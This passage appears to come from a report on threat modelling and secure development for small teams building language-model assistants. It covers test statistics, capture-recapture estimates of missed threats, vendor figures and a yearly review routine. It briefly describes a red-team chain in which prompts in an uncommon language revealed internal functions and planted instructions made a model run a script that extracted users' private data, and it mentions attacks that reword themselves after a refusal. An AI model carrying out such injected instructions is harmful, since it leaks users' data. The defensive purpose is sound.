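| 1,200 | 0.25% | 5% |

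A script can send 1,200 emails overnight, but thinking of 1,200 different attacks is much harder, and repeating an attack gives less evidence than trying a new one. If the team wrote six emails and sent each one ten times, and the model always treats the same email the same way, the team has effectively made six tries, and the upper bound is 39 per cent. For a similar reason, *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts an attack that adapts over several passes as a single trial.

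The bound also applies only to attacks like those the team tried. An attacker who rewords an attack after a refusal is using different and probably stronger attacks. When Ma and colleagues let a language model rewrite attacks in this way, some got past a filter that had stopped every fixed attack.

When a provider updates the model, the results of the 60 tries are for a product that no longer exists. Newer models tend to resist attacks better, but Bazinska and colleagues found exceptions, so an update may not help. The team should record the model's version with every result and repeat the tests when the version changes.

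A test can miss a real flaw because the tester is weak or unreliable. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four language models attacked the same insecure system 100 times each. The share of runs that exploited its SQL injection flaw ranged from 44 per cent for the weakest model to 92 per cent for the strongest. A team using the weakest model would miss the flaw in more than half of its runs, and would need five runs to cut the chance of missing it every time to about 6 per cent (0.56^5). Claude Sonnet exploited nothing in 31 of its runs, mostly because of errors in the connection to the model.

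To guard against this, the team can first run the attacks on a test copy with the control switched off. If the attacks fail there too, their failure on the real product is not evidence that the control works.

### Estimating the threats nobody found

Tests cover only the threats a team has listed, and a small team has no complete list to check its own against. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many deer live in a forest. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second group. If 60 per cent of the second group have marks, the biologists infer that they caught about 60 per cent of all the deer the first time.

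Software researchers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document. Applying it to threats works in the same way. Suppose Ana and Ben at the furniture shop search for threats separately. Ana finds 12, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Ana found 6 of Ben's 10, or 60 per cent. If she also found about 60 per cent of all the threats, her 12 imply a total of 20:

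estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different threats (12 + 10 − 6), so about four are missing. Chapman's version, which corrects for small numbers, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives a total of 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19.

Ana and Ben have to remove wrong threats before counting, since a wrong threat on one list raises the estimate. They also have to agree on which entries describe the same threat. If they decide that only four of the six match, the estimate rises from 20 to 30.

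The formula assumes that Ben is no more likely to find a threat that Ana found than one she missed. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) calls this a simplifying assumption, and it fails when Ana and Ben use the same checklist. Suppose the product has 30 threats, 15 of them on the checklist, and Ana and Ben each find 12 of those 15 and nothing else. If their misses are independent, they have about 9.6 threats in common, and the formula gives 12 × 12 ÷ 9.6 = 15, which is the number of threats on the checklist. They would conclude that they had found nearly everything, when they had missed more than half of the product's threats.

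Capture-recapture underestimated the number of flaws in the insecure banking application that ThreMoLIA was tested on. The application has 63 known flaws. Two configurations of the tool anticipated 54 and 52 of them, with 48 in common, so together they found 58 and missed five. Capture-recapture estimates the total from this overlap as 54 × 52 ÷ 48 = 58.5, which would imply that the tool had missed almost none. Both configurations ran on the same model, so they probably tended to miss the same flaws.

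Even without a shared checklist, two people tend to find the same obvious threats, which also makes the estimate too low. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues measured the error in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), using inspections of requirements documents by 25 software professionals at NASA. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates were generally too low, and no formula was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, the best formula typically gave an estimate 27 per cent too low.

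*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates, which became more accurate with a correction based on experience. A small team has no record of past inspections on which to base such a correction.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, were more optimistic. They simulated 48 kinds of two-person inspection, 1,000 times each, and checked whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting again. Chapman's version did best, and better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. An estimate can be wrong and still lead to the right decision. If a document has 30 defects, the inspectors find 20 and the formula gives 24, they will overrate their work but still be right that they found more than half. However, the simulated inspectors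 worked independently, except that some defects were harder to find than others, so the simulation does not show how well the method works when inspectors share a checklist.

For a small team, a low overlap is more informative than a high one. The two specialist teams at the truck maker found 12 and 13 valid threats with only 6 in common, which gives an estimate of 26 in total. They had found 19 between them, so they had probably missed at least several. A high overlap could mean that the list is nearly complete or that both people think alike. Ana and Ben will get a more useful estimate if they work from the same drawing with different aids, such as STRIDE for Ana and the OWASP list for Ben, and don't talk until both have finished. Dividing the product between them would artificially lower the overlap and make the estimate too high.

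### What testers find in real products

Experienced attackers can reveal flaws that a product team's own tests and estimate would miss. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses before others do, had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the red team learned, but not how many flaws it found or how often its attacks succeeded.

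One recommended approach is to start with the harm an attacker could do and work backwards to possible attacks, much as eSTRIDE starts with the valuable assets. Simple attacks written by hand often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, which helps small teams that want to test their own products.

Some of the flaws combined several weaknesses, which a list of separate threats would hide. In one operation, the red team used prompts in a less widely used language to discover a product's internal functions. It then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Other flaws had little to do with the model. A video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library, which could have let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a malicious file.

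These products came from a very large company with a long history of threat modelling, so their flaws suggest that threat modelling does not catch everything even when specialists are available. The flaws don't show how much worse the products would have been without threat modelling.

Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, publishes the only figures here on how often customers fix what testers find. It has a commercial interest in alarming results, and its customers chose to pay for a test. In Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), testers rated 32 per cent of findings in language model products as serious. Customers had fixed only 21 per cent of these serious findings, compared with 69 per cent across all kinds of product, according to Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*.

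Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, which gives the following year's figures, again puts the high-risk share of findings in language model products at 32 per cent, against 12 per cent for all products. Customers had fixed 38 per cent of these high-risk findings. This may be a real improvement, but it could also reflect changes in which findings Cobalt counted or in how long customers had to fix them.

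The share of serious findings could be high because testers report fewer minor problems in language model products, rather than because these products have more serious flaws than other software. The low repair rate is more informative. Cobalt attributes it largely to weaknesses in the models, which customers often cannot fix themselves. Some unfixed findings may therefore be harmless, if the customer has limited the damage with a control such as a refund cap but left the finding open because the model can still be fooled.

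The most common finding in Cobalt's 2024 tests of language model products was SQL injection, at 19.4 per cent of findings. The tests also found insecure output handling (14.5 per cent), prompt injection (11.5 per cent) and stored cross-site scripting (9.7 per cent), in which an attacker saves code that later runs in another user's browser. SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting are much older than language models, and together they made up 29 per cent of the findings.

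Cobalt, which sells human testing, also argues that machines cannot replace human testers. *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws* (Salivio, 2026) describes Cobalt's survey of 455 security professionals at organisations with more than 500 employees. In the survey, 78 per cent said their team had experienced an automated scanner missing a critical flaw. That is easy to believe, given how much the AI attackers' results varied on a fixed target, but the survey did not ask how often human testers miss critical flaws.

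Incident records are even harder to interpret. In Cobalt's 2026 survey, 20 per cent of organisations reported a language model security incident in the past year, 18 per cent were unsure and 19 per cent preferred not to answer. Even if everyone else answered correctly, the true share could be anywhere from 20 to 57 per cent. OWASP's incident data does not show how many products were in use without an incident.

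### The missing comparison

Neither Microsoft nor Cobalt reports separate results for products whose teams had done threat modelling, so their figures cannot show whether it helped. Jawad and colleagues noted in 2024 that few studies had examined whether threat modelling tools improve security practice. There seems to be no study comparing language model products that had been threat modelled with similar products that had not. The New York study came closest for ordinary systems, but it had no control group.

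A randomised experiment could show whether threat modelling helps more than other security work. Researchers would recruit small teams without security specialists and ask each to build the same product, such as a support assistant that can issue refunds. Half the teams, chosen at random, would spend four hours on threat modelling. The other half would spend four hours on any security work they chose, because if they spent no time on security, the experiment might only show that extra time helps.

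Outside testers would then attack each product for two days without knowing which group it came from. They would have fixed goals, such as obtaining an undeserved refund or reading another customer's address. The main result would be the share of products in which they reached at least one goal. The researchers would also need to measure how many ordinary requests each product handled correctly, because a team can make an assistant safer by making it less useful.

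Such an experiment would take a lot of testing. If the testers succeeded against 60 per cent of the products in the control group and 30 per cent of the threat-modelled ones, the researchers would need about 42 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At two days per product, that is 168 days of testing. If threat modelling only reduced the testers' success rate to 40 per cent, the researchers would need about 97 teams in each group and 388 days.

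A penetration testing company could get weaker evidence with little extra work by asking each new customer whether it had threat modelled the product, then comparing the findings for those that had and those that hadn't. Companies that do threat modelling are probably more careful in general, which would make it look more effective than it is. But they may also do it mainly for their riskiest products, which would make it look less effective.

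## Keeping it up: secure development lifecycles in a small team

A test result describes a product on the day of the test. Suppose the furniture shop's team did its threat modelling in March, and in June a developer adds a tool that lets the assistant change a delivery address. The developer forgets to check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, so any customer can now redirect someone else's order to their own home. The daily cap doesn't prevent this, because it only counts refunds. The team's notes from March are still correct, but nobody has looked at them since.

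A secure development lifecycle should catch this, because it repeats security activities when the software changes. In the furniture shop, one named person would own the threat model, and the team would review it again whenever they added a tool. The record from March would show where the tool runner checks the login and why, so two people could review the new tool in half an hour. Someone would then confirm that the missing check was in the code.

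### What the frameworks contain

The best-known lifecycle is Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which was 20 years old when Microsoft (2024) described its move to a "continuous" version. Microsoft (2026) has since extended it to AI, because model updates, new tools and changes in agent behaviour happen too fast for the older reviews. The extension covers six areas: threat modelling for AI, observability (being able to see what the system is doing), protection of the system's memory, agent identities and permissions, model publishing, and shutdown mechanisms.

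The furniture shop doesn't publish models, but it can use the other five. It has no shutdown mechanism yet. One setting that makes the tool runner send every refund to an employee would be enough, as long as whoever reads the alerts on a Sunday can change it without a developer.

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of practices that a company adds to whichever development lifecycle it uses. Few lifecycles deal with security in detail, as NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment* explains. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts the framework for companies that produce models, companies that build software on them, and companies that buy the result. A small application team belongs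 to the second group.

Booth and colleagues give threat modelling and similar risk analysis their highest priority, and suggest updating the analysis for later versions of a model. They also suggest checking that the model does not make significant security decisions without a person involved, which comes close to a test for excessive agency. But much of their other advice is about protecting training data and model weights, which a small application team never handles. Their guidance also excludes deployment and operation, so it does not cover the furniture shop's morning check of its alerts.

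Maturity models measure how well established a company's security practices are. One example is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). Its latest edition (Black Duck, 2026) is based on interviews at 111 organisations. BSIMM records what companies do, and Black Duck says it is not a roadmap or a checklist.

The other, OWASP's Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), does make recommendations. OWASP's *Quick start guide for version 2.0* describes 15 security practices in five groups, with activities at three levels of maturity. The table shows what OWASP recommends for threat modelling at each level and how much of it five people could do.

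| Level | What the company does | In a team of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threat models its high-risk products as the need arises, with a simple checklist such as STRIDE. Looks only at new functions when a product changes, and keeps the result | All of it |
| 2 | Trains staff in one standard method, defines what triggers an update, and sends the findings to the system that tracks defects | Triggers and tracking. One team hardly needs a company-wide standard |
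| 3 | Reviews existing threat models regularly, for example every year. Builds its own library of threats, has someone independent judge the quality from time to time, and automates parts of the work | The yearly review, and perhaps a few hours of an expert's time. A library needs many threat models to draw on |

A small team can therefore adopt most of level 1 and a few items from the higher levels. Choosing parts this way is normal. *Have heard of it*, based on a survey of 37 practitioners and interviews with eight, found that organisations know the published frameworks but mostly use custom ones.

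### What needs a security department

BSIMM relies on a dedicated software security group. In 2019 the average group had 13.1 people, with one member for every 73 developers, according to Security Boulevard's *[Infographic] BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019). A group that size would be almost as large as the biggest team considered here. At the same ratio, a team of five developers would get about 7 per cent of one specialist's time, or a little under three hours a week.

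The BSIMM figures come from large companies. An early round covered 26 firms whose development groups had a median of 3,000 people, and according to InformIT, only one had fewer than 100 developers. The 111 organisations in the latest edition have development groups averaging about 2,000 people.

Microsoft's AI extension also depends on ongoing research, written policies, technical standards and training for engineers, all of which need people who do little else. Some of the tasks that Booth and colleagues list are much easier in a small company. Getting a commitment from upper management may take one conversation if the founder also writes code. But continuous monitoring of every development environment, which they also rate as high priority, takes roughly as much work to set up for five developers as for fifty. A small team would probably have to buy it as a service or do without.

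### How many teams keep it up

Large organisations with security departments struggle to repeat threat modelling too. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security staff at seven organisations, each with thousands of employees, between August 2022 and February 2023. The participants overwhelmingly agreed that threat modelling is a continuous effort, but in practice teams mostly did it once and seldom went back to their threat models. One reason was that security staff were still working through a backlog of live, high-risk applications.

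Verreydt and colleagues gave no percentages because they had only 13 participants. Their sample probably makes threat modelling look better than it is, because the Dutch cyber security centre supplied the contacts, most participants were advocates of it, and no organisation in the study had tried it and given up.

Open-source projects are in some ways closer to a small application team, since many of them lack security expertise. Kaur, Powers and colleagues interviewed 25 open-source developers for *Investigating Threat Modeling Practices in Open-Source Software Projects*. Almost all of them thought about threats in an ad hoc way, which they found easy and flexible, and they saw structured methods as extra work for limited benefit. Many were volunteers, so they had less reason than a company to spend time on security. Their view was also reasonable, since nobody could have shown them that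 a structured method would make their projects safer.

Keeping up threat modelling is hardest for agile teams, which build software in short rounds called sprints, because their products change all the time. In 2022, Bernsmed and colleagues combined four studies of threat modelling in agile projects. According to a summary by Verreydt and colleagues, developers were the main people involved, and threat modelling needed to fit better into the way they build software. ITSPmagazine, a trade podcast, goes further, reporting that in four studies, probably the same ones, no agile team fully built threat modelling into its sprints, even with tools and training.

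Most recent survey figures come from companies with something to sell. Security Compass sells software that generates security requirements. Its *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025) covers 130 people at companies with at least 500 developers. Of those that do threat modelling, 45 per cent do it for every release, 18 per cent every year, and 37 per cent only once, for a product's first release. Threat Modeling Connect, a community that the vendor IriusRisk supports, covered over 60 organisations in its *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report*. In that survey, 52 per cent of respondents had no regular reporting to management. In OWASP's *SAMM Benchmark Analysis*, regular review of the threat modelling method is among the lowest-scoring questions.

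Hardly any of this evidence covers firms with fewer than 50 people. OWASP had collected only 30 SAMM assessments for its first benchmark report, mostly from multinationals. Their average maturity was 1.44 out of 3, which OWASP considers too high to represent smaller firms. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), a survey from the UK's technology department, DSIT, covers 200 software security providers, 85 per cent of them with fewer than 50 employees, and 50 AI security providers. However, it contains little about the teams that might buy their services.

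*ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL* (2025) surveyed 863 coders and found that developers' attitudes to secure coding and their security practices did not correlate with the size of their organisation. They correlated weakly with its security culture, meaning how far it supports secure work. This suggests that being small is not in itself an obstacle to secure coding. However, the survey asked about secure coding in general, so it does not show that small firms threat model as often as large ones.

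### Whether lifecycles reduce vulnerabilities

Microsoft compared versions of Windows from before and after the SDL and found fewer reported vulnerabilities in the later ones. That is what one would expect if the SDL worked, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from those of other changes. The SDL was part of a company-wide effort that followed Bill Gates's 2002 email, so other security work began at about the same time. Part of the code was new. The number of reported vulnerabilities also depends on how many people are looking for them, and attackers and researchers move on to other targets. Microsoft gives no vulnerability counts in its account of the SDL for AI.

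Comparing companies has a different problem, which can even reverse the result. Suppose two products have 40 flaws each. One team has a good lifecycle and finds, fixes and publishes 20 of its flaws, while the other does the same for only five. Counting published vulnerabilities would make the careful team's product look four times as bad, although it now has 20 flaws left and the other has 35. A fair study would need equally good testers to search both products for the same length of time. It would also have to account for money, because companies that can afford a lifecycle can usually afford better engineers and more testing.

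Security Compass reports an average risk reduction of 61.4 per cent among companies that do threat modelling, but the figure is not usable evidence for a small team. The respondents estimated it themselves, and there was no comparison group. Their estimates depended on how many serious vulnerabilities their applications would have had without threat modelling, which nobody can observe. The unit is also unclear, because the chart of their answers refers to a reduction in the number of vulnerabilities, while the headline figure is a percentage.

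The BSIMM maturity score measures which security activities a company carries out, so it could rise without any reduction in flaws. Participants that took part more than once had raised their scores by 11.1 points on average by 2019, according to Security Boulevard. OWASP warns that a team can quickly raise a low SAMM score by designing a training programme or updating its policies, and that the metrics companies use rarely show whether security spending reduces real risk.

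The most specific evidence comes from the Dutch interviews, in which participants told Verreydt and colleagues that threat modelling while buying a system had later prevented a ransomware attack. This is one case that an advocate chose to mention, but it resembles the New York result in that a particular measure stopped a particular attack. Another participant, more candid about threat modelling in general, called its value "an article of faith".

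One participant suggested checking a threat model against a penetration test, to see whether the testers found anything that the threat model lacked or that contradicted its assumptions. A small team can do the same with every bug report and incident by asking whether the threat was on the list and, if so, why the control failed. After a year the team would have perhaps ten such cases, which is too few for statistics but enough to notice, for example, that every surprise came through the order notes.

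### Why threat models lapse

The large Dutch organisations ran into much the same obstacles, and a small team will meet most of them in a different form.

Scope was hard to get right. Teams that started too early did not yet know what they were building, while those that started too late had a system too large to cover and found some design flaws that were impossible to fix. Long sessions also bored people, especially when one or two participants dominated or the discussion became very technical. One participant complained that the time STRIDE takes rises steeply with the number of data flows. The usual remedy, which OWASP recommends, is to look only at what has changed.

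Documentation was often missing or out of date, so teams spent the beginning of a session working out what the system looked like. Yskout and colleagues found the same with experts in charge. When a company wanted to revise an old threat model, it often had no practical option but to repeat the whole process. They therefore recommend recording the assumptions and the reasons for decisions as well as the results. If the furniture shop wrote in March that "tool requests are safe because every tool checks the login", a developer reading that in June would know that the new tool must check the login too, which they couldn't learn from a list of threats marked "resolved".

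Security departments could not send someone to every development team. A five-person company does not have this problem, but it may depend just as heavily on one person. If the only person who understands the threat model leaves, the company has to start again. This is a good reason to have two people at every review and to change one of them from time to time.

The Dutch participants also doubted that development teams could manage threat modelling without a facilitator from the security department. Training material alone was not enough, and some teams never read it. One participant thought that teams could do nearly everything after seeing it done once, except for the last 5 per cent, which only security experts notice. That estimate is probably too generous, given that the students missed most of the threats in the newspaper system. But it supports paying an expert to lead a small team's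 first session if the team can afford only one expert-led session.

Follow-up was the weakest point. It was mostly ad hoc and left to the team, and it depended on what the product owner (the person who decides what the team builds next) cared about that month. Fixes that needed an outside host took lengthy correspondence. Some people assumed that another team would deal with an issue, and a threat model could be hard for another team to interpret. These last two problems nearly disappear in a company with one team, but competition for time may be worse because the same five people have to win customers, answer them and fix the product.

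The developers at the German email company had asked for results in their ticket system with a named person responsible, and that is probably the easiest remedy. Security tickets then appear beside feature requests, and somebody has to decide to postpone them. The team should create tickets only for the threats it has decided to act on. One Dutch participant pointed out that a tool that created them automatically could produce ten thousand.

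### Wanting to do it and having to do it

Most of the organisations that Verreydt and colleagues studied encouraged threat modelling but seldom required it, except for some sensitive applications. Participants thought the motivation had to come from the developers. One said that "the moment you start forcing threat modeling, people naturally lose enthusiasm". Another expected that people under a compliance rule would stop writing things down. When a policy did require threat modelling, teams were more likely to ignore the results, because the aim had become to complete a checklist.

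These opinions come from security staff who like threat modelling, and nobody compared teams that had to do it with teams that chose to. They are plausible, though, because an inspector can see only the document, and a team can produce that without the thinking that makes threat modelling worthwhile, especially with a language model's help.

Rules do work for other security practices. Black Duck attributes much of the recent change among its 111 organisations to regulation, with nearly 30 per cent more of them producing a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. An outsider can check the list against the software, so rules may suit practices whose results someone can verify. By the same reasoning, the rule "we threat model everything" is weaker than "the tool runner refuses any request on another customer's order, and a test proves it".

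Fear is not a reliable motive either. According to *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL*, in almost half of cases code security did not improve after a breach, or improved only for a short time. In *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) surveyed coders' workplaces globally and found that company statements have little effect without support. In a team of five, support mostly means that the founder counts the half hour as work and accepts that it may delay a feature by a day.

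Small teams will still have to deal with compliance, usually when a large customer sends a security questionnaire. Over half of the providers in DSIT's survey said that clients come to them to meet regulatory requirements, and just under half mentioned contracts. A team that keeps its drawing, list of accepted risks and test results in one place can answer most of such a questionnaire. It should not write a separate threat model for the customer, because it would then have two to maintain and would probably keep up only the one that brings in money.

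### Twenty-one hours a year

No study has tested a minimum routine for a small team. The following budget is an illustration, which tries to be small enough that a busy team would actually stick to it:

first session: 3 people × 3 hours = 9 person-hours

changes: 12 changes × 2 people × ½ hour = 12 person-hours

total: 21 person-hours a year

The newspaper students spent an average of 25.1 person-hours per analysis. Respondents to the Security Compass survey, all at much larger companies, spent over 12 days across the steps of threat modelling, though that figure counts every answer of "weeks" as 15 days.

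In the project that Yskout and colleagues broke down by phase, experts spent about a third of their time on the drawing, a little over a third on finding threats, and most of the rest on preparing and presenting the result. If the furniture shop divided its three hours similarly, it would spend ten minutes agreeing on what matters most, an hour drawing the product and writing the notes beside the model, an hour looking for threats, and 50 minutes choosing controls and naming an owner for each.

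At the rates students managed in ordinary software, three people would find perhaps only three to five valid threats in an hour of searching, so the session should start with the refund money and the customers' addresses. A team with a second free afternoon should probably use it to apply the OWASP list to each process.

The remaining 12 hours are for reviewing changes. A team that ships every week makes about 50 changes a year. Most, such as a new button or a reworded page, need no review, but four kinds of change do.

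| Trigger | In the furniture shop | What the two reviewers ask |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The assistant can change a delivery address | What is the worst request a stranger could get the model to make, and which code would refuse it? |
| A new data source | The search starts to include product reviews | Who can write this text, and what can the model do after reading it? |
| A new model version | The provider retires the version that the team had pinned | Do the stored attacks still fail, and do ordinary requests still work? |
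| A new group of users | Interior designers can order on account for their clients | Whose orders may these people see, and does the code know the difference? |

OWASP also lists a change of technology and a move to a new environment as example triggers. A team could hold a longer session after either one, because many of its earlier assumptions may no longer hold. It could do the same if two reviewers are still finding threats after half an hour.

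Somebody has to notice when a change should trigger a review. The Dutch participants thought that threat modelling should become part of a team's normal workflow, and they liked the idea of software that prompts a review when a change may bring new threats. None of their organisations had this, mostly because the tools did not exist. The furniture shop can build a crude version, because the list of tools and the name of the model are each stored in one or two files. A short script can block any change to those files until two people have signed it off. New data sources and new users are harder to detect automatically, so the form that developers fill in for each change could include a one-line question about them, which is about as much of a template as a team of five needs.

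The record of a review can be equally short. One from June might read: "New tool, changes delivery address. Threat: a customer redirects someone else's order. Control: the tool runner checks the login, and refuses changes once the driver has loaded the order. Ana, done and tested 14 June." The tool does not go live until the record includes the date the control was done and tested.

The 21 hours don't include building the controls, writing the tests or reading the alerts. Five minutes of alerts each morning adds up to about 19 hours over 230 working days, nearly as much as all the threat modelling. The stored attacks should also run on a schedule, perhaps every month, in case the provider changes a model that the team has not pinned.

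From the second year, the three-hour session becomes a review of the existing threat model. The team compares the drawing with what the server does now and checks whether the people who accepted each risk would still accept it. A refund cap of 500 euros a day may have suited a shop with ten refunds a day, but once the shop has 40, honest customers will use it up before the day is over and somebody will want to raise it.
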